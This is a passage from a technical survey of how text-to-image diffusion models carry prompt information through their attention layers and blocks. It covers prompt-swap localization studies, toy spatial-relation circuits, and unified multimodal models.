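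Actual loss of information is more plausible for CLIP-style encoders. In the *i1* experiments, the CLIP-style encoder remained the weakest even with an adapter of two transformer blocks. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, most of the consistent colour failures had no correct intermediate picture for at least one object. Neither result proves that the information is gone, since a different adapter or generator might still recover it. For T5Gemma, adapters larger than two blocks brought only marginal gains. The remaining failures must come from information missing in the vectors or from how the generator uses them.

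## How attention layers carry the prompt into an image

To study how the generator uses the encoder's vectors, researchers first plotted where each word's attention falls in the image. Later they began giving individual attention layers a different prompt, a method that comes closer to showing which layers determine an attribute.

### Attention maps

Two papers from 2022 popularised maps of each word's cross-attention weights. One of them, *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022), uses the maps for editing. The method generates an image from one prompt and saves the attention weights. It then starts again from the same noise with an edited prompt, using the saved weights for part of the denoising but still taking the values from the edited prompt. Changing "a blue pizza" to "a green pizza" this way should recolour the pizza without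 moving it, because the saved weights fix the layout while the new values supply the colour.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, used the maps to show which part of a picture each word corresponds to. The layers of a U-Net work at different resolutions, so DAAM enlarges all the maps for a word to one size and adds them up:

$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\tilde{A}^{(t,l,h)}_k[x,y].$$

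Here $\tilde{A}^{(t,l,h)}_k$ is the enlarged map for token $k$ from head $h$ of layer $l$ at denoising step $t$, and $D_k[x,y]$ is the word's total weight at point $(x,y)$ of the image. Maps for nouns often follow an object's outline closely enough that researchers use them to cut objects out of images.

Prompt-to-Prompt changes the attention weights and observes the result, so it does show that they influence the layout. A DAAM map only records the weights. It adds them up across all heads, layers and steps, counting each equally, including any whose output doesn't affect the picture. Self-attention layers also move information between image positions, so a patch of crust can turn blue even if "blue" has almost no weight there. Because the map merges all the layers, it can't show which of them matter.

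### Giving a few layers a different prompt

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) first tested whether the 2023 causal tracing results held for other models. They found the single decisive text-encoder state in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd, and concluded that such a state arises only when a CLIP encoder is used alone. SDXL combines two CLIP-type encoders, and restoring a state in one leaves the other's corrupted output in place, which may explain the SDXL result. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, tokens after the key phrase also hold information about it.

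Tracing in the U-Net was no more consistent. Many layers could restore a concept in Stable Diffusion 2.1, about 5 per cent of layers could in SDXL, and none had a strong effect in DeepFloyd. The team therefore tried a different intervention, which they named LocoGen. LocoGen gives a few cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest and works as follows:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
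2. Generate an image in which $m$ neighbouring cross-attention layers receive the second prompt at every denoising step, while all other layers receive the first.
3. Repeat this for every possible run of $m$ neighbouring layers, starting from the same noise, and measure with the CLIP score how far the attribute has changed.
4. Find the smallest $m$ for which some run of layers changes the attribute by more than a set threshold.

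The restriction to neighbours keeps the search small. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which allow 54,740 sets of three but only 68 runs of three neighbours. The restriction also prevents the method from finding an attribute whose control is split between distant layers.

The table gives the layer where the controlling run starts. A run is two or three layers long in the Stable Diffusion models and three to five in SDXL.

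| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | varies by prompt | varies by prompt | varies by prompt |

"Facts" are prompts such as "the President of the United States", for which the replacement prompt names a particular person. In DeepFloyd, layers starting at 6 controlled who appeared as the British monarch, and layers starting at 12 controlled who appeared as the president. A few layers were enough for each prompt, but which layers they were varied from one fact to another.

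Five people compared 132 pairs of normal and altered images and confirmed the intended change in about 93 per cent of judgements. For facts, the researchers looked for a rise in similarity to the replacement prompt, which tests whether the image follows the new instruction. For style and objects, they looked for a fall in similarity to the original prompt, which is weaker evidence because a damaged image would also score lower. However, the layers did receive a valid prompt rather than noise.

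LocoGen found only a few decisive cross-attention layers, while the 2023 tracing study found many effective sites in the U-Net. These results are compatible because tracing restores a layer's whole output, including what earlier layers contributed, while LocoGen changes only what a layer takes directly from the prompt. A style can enter the image representation at layers 8 and 9 and then be present in many places, so restoring any one of them could bring the style back.

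OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, has the same controlling layers as the original model. Basu, Rezaei and colleagues infer that the locations of these layers depend more on architecture than on training data. But fine-tuning starts from already trained weights, so it may not have changed what these layers do. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder, the layers that control objects and facts are in different places.

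A small fraction of a layer's neurons may control style. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, switching off 50 to 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the keys and values of the controlling layers removed an artist's style. Image quality fell as more neurons were switched off, so some of them probably serve other purposes too.

### Words drawn inside the picture

Text in images allows a more exact test, because software can check which word appears. Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, used pairs of prompts that differed only in the word to be written, such as 'A sign that says "STOP"' and the same prompt with another word in place of "STOP". They used 200 prompts to search for the layers that determine the written word and kept 600 others for testing. They read the images with a plain text-recognition program, because multimodal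 models tended to infer the word from the rest of the scene.

Researchers ran SDXL and DeepFloyd on one prompt while feeding a second prompt to one cross-attention layer at a time. This method doesn't work in Stable Diffusion 3, because its middle blocks never receive the text encoder's original output. For that model, they used activation patching, copying one block's keys and values for the text tokens from a run on the second prompt into a run on the first.

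| Model | Decisive layers | Attention layers in total | Share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 55, 56 and 57 | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd | 17 | 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 | 24 | 0.23% |

These layers help select the word, but the rest of the network draws the letters, so the small percentages don't measure how much of the model is needed to produce lettering. The search also covered only attention layers.

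The researchers varied how many SDXL layers received the second prompt. The text scores below (F1, from 0 to 1) measure how well the letters in the image match each word. The scores don't start at zero because different words share letters. The last column measures the whole image's similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

| Layers given the second prompt | Match to first word | Match to second word | Similarity to original image |
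|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55 and 56 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55 to 57 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 54 to 63 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| All 70 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Patching layer 55 alone spoils the first word without producing the second. Patching three layers makes the second word appear almost as well as if the user had typed it, closing $(0.32-0.19)/(0.34-0.19)$, or about 87 per cent, of the gap in the patching score. This meets the working definition of "decided", as far as SDXL can render words.

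The layers also carried little of the rest of the prompt into the image. When they received a prompt with a different word and a different scene, the image showed the new word but kept the old scene. In SDXL, the image's similarity was 0.72 to the old scene description and 0.44 to the new one.

Stable Diffusion 3 fits the claim of a single decisive layer less well. In the same experiment, patching block 10 lowered the match to the first word from 0.54 to 0.27 but raised the match to the second only from 0.23 to 0.33. If the second word would normally be as legible as the first, the patch closed about a third of the gap, compared with about three quarters for DeepFloyd's single layer. A modified Prompt-to-Prompt that wasn't confined to block 10 also wrote the new word better in Stable Diffusion 3, scoring 0.90 on simple prompts against 0.68 for the one-block patch, though it changed more of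 the picture. Block 10 has the strongest effect of any single block in that model, but other blocks must also contribute to the word.

Another experiment with Stable Diffusion 3 shows that one word can affect an image by more than one path. The prompt described a man with a strong emotion on his face, holding a sign that bore an insult. Replacing the insult with a mild phrase throughout the model made his expression more neutral. Replacing it only in block 10 changed the sign but left his face angry or fearful, so the word's effect on the face passes largely through other blocks.

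### Finding the important blocks in joint attention

*Seg4Diff* (2025) examined how each block of Stable Diffusion 3 contributes to the overall match between image and prompt. Using 50 varied prompts, the researchers blurred the attention weights from image positions to text tokens, one block at a time. Blurring keeps the total weight on the text the same but spreads it over neighbouring tokens. In "a brown bird and a blue bear", for example, a position that had most of its weight on "blue" now also has weight on "a" and "bear".

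Blurring block 9 produced images that had little to do with the prompt, while blurring most other blocks changed only details. Block 9's value vectors for text were also unusually large compared with those for image positions. Its attention maps outlined objects best, so here the maps and the intervention point to the same block. Different heads within the block covered different parts of an object, such as a bear's ears and legs, and only the average over heads covered the whole animal. Block 9 is also next to the block that Staniszewski and colleagues linked to lettering, if both teams number the blocks the same way.

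The same tests also identified block 9 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and blocks 12 and 17 in FLUX.1-dev, where they covered only the first 19 of 57 blocks. Because blurring is a form of damage, the tests show that the model needs accurate attention in these blocks, but not that swapping their text input would make the image follow another prompt. The team had switched off the T5 encoder in Stable Diffusion 3 to save memory, leaving only the two CLIP encoders. With T5 on, the blocks' roles might differ.

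### Removing blocks, or only their text

*TexTailor* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three interventions on single blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (38 blocks), FLUX.1-dev (57) and Qwen-Image (60): removing the whole block, setting its text vectors to zero, and doubling them. The 633 prompts tested colours, shapes and spatial relations. A vision-language model judged the images, and the results are averages over five noise seeds.

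Removing one of the first six or last few blocks did the most damage. Removing a middle block did little, with exceptions such as block 18 of FLUX, which is near the point where its text and image streams merge. Setting a block's text vectors to zero usually did more harm than removing the whole block. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, this harm was greatest in roughly the first 20 blocks, and in FLUX it was concentrated in the blocks that keep separate weights for text and image. Zeroing the text in late blocks hardly affected how well the picture matched the prompt. Qwen-Image was more robust, since only its first and last few blocks mattered much and later blocks compensated for damage in the middle.

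The researchers conclude that early blocks establish what the picture contains and late blocks refine its details. But zeroing the text vectors exaggerates this contrast if the zeros carry over to later blocks. Zeroing at block 5 would then deprive every later block of the text, while zeroing at block 35 would affect only the last few. This could also explain why removing a block does less harm, since the text vectors then pass to the next block unchanged.

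Colour, shape and spatial relations had similar curves across the blocks, but the same blocks may not decide all three. Zeroing removes the entire prompt from a block, so it would produce similar curves even if separate heads within the block handled each attribute. Separating the attributes would require swapping between prompts that differ only in colour, or only in position.

Strengthening the text gives some evidence of how widely control is spread. After the first tests, Li, Yang and colleagues multiplied the text vectors by 1.5 in a few blocks where doubling had helped. The table shows FLUX's scores on T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts that combine several objects and properties:

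| Blocks strengthened in FLUX.1-dev | Colour | Shape | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
| Five selected blocks | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| Five random blocks | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
| All blocks | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |

Random blocks gave more than half of the improvement in colour and spatial relations but less than a third of the improvement in shape. If only a few blocks used the prompt, a random choice would rarely help this much. The selected blocks still did better, so the blocks don't all contribute equally.

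Other work on these two model families also finds that blocks differ, but does not agree on what each block does. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) weakened the constant component of the internal signal at chosen blocks to make images more varied. The attributes that changed depended on the block, and in FLUX.1-dev they were mostly texture and colour. The pattern from Stable Diffusion 3.5 did not hold in FLUX.

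### Early and late in the denoising process

All the blocks run at every denoising step, so early blocks and early steps are different things. An attribute could depend on late blocks at the first step, or on early blocks at every step.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced the influence of the prompt and the developing image together in FLUX.1-schnell, a version of FLUX that needs only four steps. They approximated each feed-forward layer in the first 16 blocks with a wider network in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. They then calculated how much each feature, in the text or the image, contributed to later ones. The contributions came more from the prompt at early steps and more from the developing image at later steps. FLUX.1-dev showed the same shift, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed a shift in the same direction.

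The researchers also studied colour priors, in which an object's usual colour overrides the requested one, as might happen with the blue pizza. Changing a group of features identified using the calculation corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, with the same overall strength of intervention. This suggests that colour in FLUX depends on several features together. The method holds the attention weights fixed, so it can show what passes between tokens but not why attention connects them, and it doesn't model FLUX's later blocks. The researchers also chose their examples after inspecting about 2,000 features, so the examples aren't a random sample of how the model handles colour.

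Lettering seems to depend on the prompt for longer than layout does. Staniszewski and colleagues found that they could leave the first few steps unpatched and still change the word, while disturbing the picture less. In Stable Diffusion 3, leaving the first two of 28 steps unpatched lowered the match to the new word from 0.68 to 0.53 on simple sign prompts, but raised it slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41, on more complex prompts.

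### Recent open models

The most recent models in these experiments use language models as encoders, which adds a new kind of text token. Qwen-Image wraps every prompt in a chat template, and five of the template's tokens remain after the prompt when the text enters the generator. In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on short prompts these five tokens received 76 per cent of the attention from image positions to text, and the requested objects and their properties received the rest. On long prompts, averaging 82 tokens, the template's share fell to 29 per cent, though each template token still received about seven times as much attention as each prompt token.

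The template tokens contained almost no information about the prompt when they left the encoder. Replacing them with an average over 100 other prompts left the image nearly the same, with a median similarity of 0.99. They acquired the information inside the generator, as padding tokens do in FLUX. In the first block, image positions took the content directly from the prompt tokens. In the second block, the template tokens picked up the object's identity from the image positions. Deeper blocks then used the template tokens to keep the object the same.

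The attention maps were misleading here, because the heads that attended most to the prompt's own words had little influence on the image. Removing a quarter of all heads, starting with those, lowered GenEval accuracy by only 1.4 points. But the team removed them only during the late denoising steps, and GenEval prompts average eight tokens. The same heads may matter more in earlier steps, or for long prompts with many details to keep apart.

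The results were similar in Qwen-Image-2512, an update that *RT-Lynx* (2026) dates to December 2025. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) ran a proper swap test on FLUX.2, another recent open model, but for editing a reference image and not for prompts alone. They ran the same instruction, such as "draw a chair in this color", with two different reference images, and copied the text tokens' internal vectors from the first run into the second. The output took on the colour or style of the first reference, but never the identity of a person in it.

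Blocking attention showed the same division. Colour and style disappeared when text tokens could no longer attend to the reference image, while a person's identity disappeared when image positions could no longer do so. Text vectors in FLUX.2 therefore carry colour and style to the output even when the instruction doesn't name them. None of these experiments used a model known to date from 2026, so they can't show whether this year's open models work the same way.

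### Where control is concentrated

| Model | Attribute | Intervention | Extent of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, OpenJourney | Style, objects, facts | Prompt swap | Concentrated in two or three layers |
| SDXL | Style, objects, facts, lettering | Prompt swap | Concentrated in three to five of 70 layers |
| DeepFloyd | Style, objects, facts | Prompt swap | Concentrated, but the place depends on the prompt |
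| DeepFloyd | Lettering | Prompt swap | Mostly in one layer |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Lettering | Key and value swap | Strongest in one block, with others contributing |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | General match to the prompt | Blurred attention | One block stands out |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev | Colour, shape, spatial relations | Text removed or strengthened | Spread over many blocks, mostly early |
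| Qwen-Image | Colour, shape, spatial relations | Text removed or strengthened | Spread, with later blocks compensating |
| Qwen-Image | Object identity | Several interventions on tokens and heads | Enters in the first block, then maintained across many |
| FLUX.2, editing only | Colour and style of a reference image | Text-vector swap | Carried by text tokens; no single decisive block shown |

Control over the image looks concentrated in the older models and spread out in the newer ones, but the tests also differed. Nearly all the evidence for concentration comes from swapping one attribute, while most of the evidence for spread comes from removing or strengthening the whole text. The best comparison between the two groups is lettering in Stable Diffusion 3, which researchers tested with nearly the same swap they used in the U-Nets. Control over lettering was less concentrated there than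 in SDXL or DeepFloyd, which suggests that joint attention does spread control somewhat, though this is one attribute in one model.

The layer-by-layer swaps also left out colours and spatial relations, which image models often get wrong. Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and DeepFloyd differ in encoder, generator and training data, and any of these could explain why their controlling layers are in different positions. Isolating the encoder's effect would require training models that differ only in their encoders.

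## A controlled test in which the encoder changes where spatial relations are worked out

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on the same pictures and captions, changing only the text encoder. They then traced how each generator turned a phrase such as "to the left of" into a layout.

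### The task and the encoders

Each of the 10,000 training images shows two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. A typical caption is "red square is above blue circle". The tests cover eight relations, four straight and four diagonal. Each relation has two or three paraphrases, such as "higher than" for "above". The captions omit each colour word half the time.

The generator copies the design of PixArt, a family of open image models in which the prompt reaches the image only through cross-attention. The largest version has 12 layers with 12 heads each and works on a grid of 8 by 8 image positions. Wang, Fan and Pan paired it with a frozen T5 encoder and with two encoders that had no language training. Both of these give every token a fixed random vector, but only one adds a standard code for the token's position in the sentence. The random vectors contain no information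 about neighbouring words, so the generator has to combine the words itself. The researchers later added a CLIP encoder for comparison.

Image-processing software scored the pictures by finding the coloured outlines, counting their corners and comparing their centres. It marked the spatial relation as correct only if the picture also contained both requested objects.

| Text encoder | Right shapes | Right colours | Colours on the right shapes | Right relation |
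|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with positions | 0.877 | 0.928 | 0.855 | 0.843 |
| Random vectors without positions | 0.859 | 0.899 | 0.415 | 0.207 |
| T5 | 0.857 | 0.892 | 0.820 | 0.808 |
| CLIP | 0.806 | 0.900 | 0.772 | 0.759 |

When the generator drew the shapes correctly, it also placed them correctly more than 98 per cent of the time with either T5 or positioned random vectors (the last column divided by the one before it). Without positions, "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" are the same collection of vectors. The scores in that row roughly halve at each of the last two columns, as if the model picked at random which shape was red and then which one went on top.

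All the successful models learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour belonged to which shape, and finally spatial relations. The T5 models learned faster, which was the first sign that they might be solving the task differently.

### With random vectors, one head marks a region and another draws the shape

Each of the 144 heads produces an attention map at every denoising step, which makes too many to inspect by eye. Wang, Fan and Pan therefore grouped the image positions by what appeared there (square, circle, triangle or background) and the tokens by type (relation, shape, colour or filler), then averaged the attention between each pair of groups. In the model with positioned random vectors, head 8 of layer 2 (numbering from zero) stood out. In this head, the positions of the first-named object attended strongly to the relation word from the first step, when the image was still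 pure noise.

Since there is no picture to consult at that point, the head must be using the positions themselves. The researchers checked this by calculating the attention score directly from the trained weights:

$$\Phi_m(s)=\big(p_sW_Q\big)\cdot\big(a(r_m)\,W_K\big).$$

Here $p_s$ is the code for image position $s$, $r_m$ is the vector for relation word $m$, and $a$ is the small trained network that adapts text vectors for the generator. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices. The result is the score the relation word would get at position $s$ if the image representation contained only the position. Calculating this score for all 64 positions gives a map of the canvas without generating an image.

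For "above", the scores in the map rise smoothly from the bottom of the canvas to the top. The other relations give slopes in their own directions, and the map for "below and to the right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The softmax turns a slope in the scores into a slope in the attention weights. Suppose that "above" scores 2 at the top, 0 in the middle and −2 at the bottom, and that a single competing token scores 0 everywhere. The weights on "above" are then 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Positions near the top therefore receive much more of the head's output, which tags them as the place where the first-named object belongs.

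A second head, at layer 4, head 3, connects each object's positions to the word for its shape. It does this regardless of the relation or which shape comes first in the prompt, and it is most active between steps 4 and 8 of 14, around the time the two objects become visible. To test whether it uses the relation head's tag, the researchers gave it an artificial input made of the position codes plus the relation head's output. The tagged positions attended to "square", but this pattern was weak without the tag.

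Removing the relation head's attention to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent, while doing the same to other heads had negligible effects. The starting value is lower than the 84 per cent in the table, so the drop is only meaningful within this experiment. The main scoring rule accepts a diagonal layout for a straight relation. Under that rule, two correctly drawn shapes at random positions would pass about 42 per cent of the time for straight relations and 18 per cent for diagonal ones, or about 30 per cent overall. An accuracy of 33 per cent could therefore mean that the model had almost no control left over the layout.

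Removing the second head's attention to the shape words had a smaller effect, lowering shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. Evidently, other parts of the generator can also supply the shape.

The relation head also appeared in two smaller models with the same encoder. The smallest model, with three layers, had no such head and got the relation right in fewer than 10 per cent of images.

### With T5, the second shape word carries the relation

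The same search found no clear relation head in the T5 model. Wang, Fan and Pan therefore hid one word at a time from the generator's attention. Hiding the relation word, a colour word or a filler word had little effect. Hiding the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by about 15 points, and hiding the second lowered it by about 50. T5 had mixed the relation into the representations of the shape words before the generator received them.

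The 50-point loss isn't enough to prove this. Without the second shape word, the generator has no information about which shape to draw, and shape and binding accuracy also fell by about 50 points. A picture without the right objects fails the relation test, so most of the loss could come from wrong shapes. Hiding the end-of-sentence token doesn't isolate the relation either, because it ruined every score.

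The better evidence comes from editing the vectors. Wang, Fan and Pan approximated the T5 vector of the second shape word as a sum:

$$V^{*}_{\text{shape2}}\approx\mu+V_{\text{shape2}}+V_{\text{colour2}}+V_{\text{shape1}}+V_{\text{rel}}.$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average over all prompts, and each of the others depends on one property of the prompt. In a balanced set of prompts, the factor vector for "upper right" is the average vector of the second shape word across all "upper right" prompts, minus $\mu$. Together the factors explained 73 per cent of the variation in the T5 vectors. The shape alone accounted for 37.5 per cent and the relation for 12.1 per cent. In the output of the generator's adapter, these shares were 14.9 and 21.3 per cent, so training had made the adapter amplify the relation.

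The researchers then swapped one relation for another inside the vector. For "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they edited only the vector for "square":

$$V'=V^{*}_{\text{square}}-V_{\text{lower left}}+3\,V_{\text{lower right}}.$$

The circle moved to the lower right of the square, and both objects kept their shapes and colours. Substituting other relations also moved the objects to match. This comes close to the working definition of "decided", because the picture followed the substituted relation even though the prompt's relation word stayed the same. However, the substitution used the new factor at three times its natural strength. The extra strength may have been needed to outweigh the first shape word, which still carried the old relation.

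The researchers found a relation head in this model too by repeating the query-key calculation with the relation factor in place of a relation word's vector. They compared each head's map with an ideal slope in the direction of the relation. Head 7 in layer 3 matched the slope almost perfectly but in reverse, with an average cosine similarity of −0.98. The reversal makes sense because, if the square is above the circle, the positions that should attend to "circle" are at the bottom.

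Both generators convert a relation into a slope across the canvas, but one gets the relation from the relation word and needs a second head to get the shape, while the other can get both from a single vector.

Li and Wang's follow-up, *A Two-Stage Cross-Attention Circuit for Spatial-Relation Binding in Small Diffusion Transformers*, makes the contrast less clear. They studied a six-layer model with a T5 encoder. Zeroing one head in its first layer lowered relation accuracy from 0.84 to 0.35, and also zeroing a head in the next layer brought the total loss to 64 points. A later stage, spread across layer 2, handled colours and shapes. Removing that stage alone did almost nothing, but removing it together with layer 0 did much more damage than the two separate losses would predict. So models with random vectors are not the only ones that use two stages. Li and Wang also describe the early heads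 as turning relation tokens into directional patterns, whereas the first study found that hiding the relation word hardly mattered. Both findings could be correct if these heads respond to the relation in any token that contains it, because they could then use the relation word without depending on it.

### One extra word

The two main models score about the same on prompts worded like their training captions. Small changes in wording separate them. The captions contain "the" in phrases such as "to the left of", but never directly before a shape. The table gives relation accuracy for five wordings, with the binding score (colours on the right shapes) for T5 in the last column:

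| Wording | Random vectors with positions | CLIP | T5 | T5, binding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square is above circle | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.808 | 0.820 |
| square is above the circle | 0.862 | 0.782 | 0.498 | 0.894 |
| square above circle | 0.823 | 0.762 | 0.608 | 0.825 |
| square above the circle | 0.842 | 0.768 | 0.400 | 0.925 |
| the square is above the circle | 0.833 | 0.794 | 0.529 | 0.896 |

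Adding a single "the" lowers the T5 model's relation accuracy from 0.808 to 0.498, even though its binding accuracy rises from 0.820 to 0.894. Among pictures with the right objects, the share with the right layout falls from over 98 per cent to about 56 per cent. The random-vector model hardly changes, except under the stricter scoring rule, which requires the exact relation. Under that rule, adding "the" before both shapes lowers its accuracy from 0.758 to 0.614 and the T5 model's from 0.749 to 0.309.

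The T5 errors lean in one direction. Across all eight relations the average displacement between the shapes should be near zero, and with the original wording it was within a pixel of zero on each axis. With "the" before the second shape, the first shape was on average 34 pixels too far left and 25 too high, on a canvas 128 pixels wide. (Wang, Fan and Pan describe the bias as towards the lower left, but by their own sign convention these averages point to the upper left.)

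The researchers averaged the change that "the" causes in the vector of the second shape word, and found that it overlaps with the factor vectors for some of the relations. This suggests that the generator treats part of the change as an instruction about position. The slope produced by the relation head was badly distorted, and its cosine similarity to the ideal went from −0.98 to 0.45.

An average shift like this doesn't erase the difference between "above" and "below". T5 may still represent the relation well in the longer sentence, but in a form that the generator wasn't trained on. Including "the" before a shape in some training captions might have prevented the problem without changing the encoder.

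Two other rewordings, reversing the sentence order and replacing a colour word with a synonym, also severely reduced the T5 model's relation accuracy but left its objects almost intact. The random-vector model was more stable, but its encoder has vectors only for tokens in the training captions, so that stability can't extend to new words. Handling new words is a large part of the reason to use a pretrained encoder.

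Wang, Fan and Pan attribute T5's fragility to the generator reading both the relation and the object from one word. Their CLIP experiment is evidence that this explanation is incomplete. In a smaller CLIP model, hiding the relation word again had little effect, and hiding the second shape word did the most damage. Two heads in the first layer turned the relation factor into slopes, and removing both pushed relation accuracy towards chance. Although this model depended on the second shape word as T5 did, its relation accuracy was 0.814 without "the" and 0.819 with it. Reading everything from one word makes a model vulnerable to shifts in that word's vector, but the size and direction of the shift caused by an extra "the" depend on the encoder.

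### The same tools on a pretrained model

PixArt-Sigma has the same general design as the toy models and also uses a T5 encoder, but its training data was ordinary images and captions. Wang, Fan and Pan tested it on 30 pairs of objects. It showed a non-trivial ability to draw the requested relation for only 8 pairs. The other pairs provided little successful behaviour to trace, partly because the model tended to put certain objects on the same side regardless of the prompt.

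The researchers then hid words one at a time from the most successful prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human". Most of the spatial information was in the relation word, with some spread across the nouns. They call this consistent with the toy results, but it is nearly the reverse of what happened in the toy T5 model, which could do without the relation word. Their weight calculation also identified three heads as likely to handle spatial relations, though they treat such heads as candidates until an ablation confirms what they do. A single prompt also can't establish how the model handles relations in general.

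Other work on pretrained models partially supports mixing between words. Yiflach, Atzmon and Chechik (2025), in *Data-Driven Loss Functions for Inference-Time Optimization in Text-to-Image*, trained a classifier to identify a spatial relation from the attention maps of the two object words, using Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 models. They obtained the maps by inversion, which starts from an existing image and a prompt and recovers the noise that would produce the image. When the image showed a dog to the left of a cat but the prompt described the dog as above the cat, the classifier predicted "above". Information about the relation word had reached the maps of the object words, though the generator may not use it to place objects. In FLUX, joint attention could also have mixed the words after they left the encoder.

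*Follow the Flow* (2025) found that in pretrained systems, information about a word or phrase mostly stays within that phrase's own tokens, though it sometimes leaks into others. In "a pool by a table", "pool" can turn the table into a billiard table. This finding fits PixArt-Sigma's reliance on the relation word better than it fits the toy T5 model. For many prompts, mixing information between tokens may hardly matter. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) replaced each token's vector with its average over many unrelated sentences, which removes information about word order and the rest of the prompt, and found that image models could still handle relatively simple prompts. But without word order, these vectors can't specify which of two objects belongs on the left.

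*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* concludes on its project page that the mechanism a model learns depends on its text encoder, not on its diffusion backbone. This is well supported within the toy task, where the generator's design and the training data stayed the same. In both the toy model with a T5 encoder and PixArt-Sigma, the encoder supplies a relation word and nouns that carry some of the relation, yet the two generators seem to favour different words. This comparison suggests a limit to the conclusion, which is that the encoder determines which copies of the relation are available, but training can still influence which ones the generator learns to use.

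Researchers can use a toy model to prove that two generators with nearly equal scores work differently inside, and to check each step of a mechanism. They can't use it to establish how common either mechanism is in large models, which are given far more varied captions and have to place thousands of kinds of object. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) tested how well the important components of a smaller model predict those of a larger one, across two model families and six tasks. The predictions were partly successful and got worse as the gap between the models grew. The gap between a model trained on 10,000 pictures of coloured shapes and a commercial image generator is very large.

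The scores of large models also don't show whether better encoders would fix their spatial errors. In *Everything in Its Place*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 image models released by 2025 on long prompts, using multiple-choice questions about the pictures. On questions about position, where guessing gives about 20 per cent, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 19.5, PixArt-Sigma 43.7 and the best model, Seedream 4.0, 57.2. They identify the text encoder as a key factor, because models with T5 or a language model as encoder did better than those with CLIP alone. But the stronger models also differ in size and training data. PixArt-Sigma's predecessor, PixArt-alpha, scored only 29.2 on position, although both models have T5 encoders and generators of 0.6 billion parameters.

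## When the generator does not use what it has been told

A better encoder helps only if the generator uses what the encoder supplies, and the prompt is just one of several influences on the output. When a denoiser generates the crust of a blue pizza, it receives both the prompt and the half-finished picture around the crust. In almost all training images, similar surroundings came with a golden crust, so the model has learned to expect one. It may represent "blue" but give it too little influence to overcome this learned expectation, or prior. Language models can fail in a similar way when they print a word that the prompt forbids.

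A wrong picture could mean that the model's prior overrode the prompt, that the model lacked a fact the prompt relies on, or that it failed to infer what the prompt requires. These explanations are easier to separate in unified multimodal models, which interpret and produce both text and images, because a researcher can request the same content as a sentence and as a picture.

### Drawing the answer to a sum

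*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniSandbox, a set of synthetic tasks meant to show whether a model fails because it lacks knowledge, reasons incorrectly, or does not transfer information from the part that interprets the prompt to the part that draws the image. Because the tasks are synthetic, a model is unlikely to succeed by recalling a captioned image from its training data.

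The arithmetic tasks give the number of objects to draw as a calculation, such as 3 − 2 erasers. All results are below seven, so that trouble with drawing many objects doesn't affect the score. The mapping tasks give arbitrary rules, such as "A" stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and ask for the animal that "A" represents. Each set of rules comes with two prompts that have different answers, and the model must get both right. To score a picture, a multimodal model captions it, then compares the caption with the correct answer without looking at the picture again.

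For the knowledge tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the interpreting part on profiles of invented people. One profile describes Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries and sunflowers. They used text to check that the model had learned the profiles, then asked it for a picture of Kaelorix's favourite fruit or a portrait of the person who matched a description.

| Model | Arithmetic, one step | Arithmetic, three steps | Mapping, one step | Mapping, three steps | Fact from name | Person from facts |
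|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| BLIP3o | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| BAGEL | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
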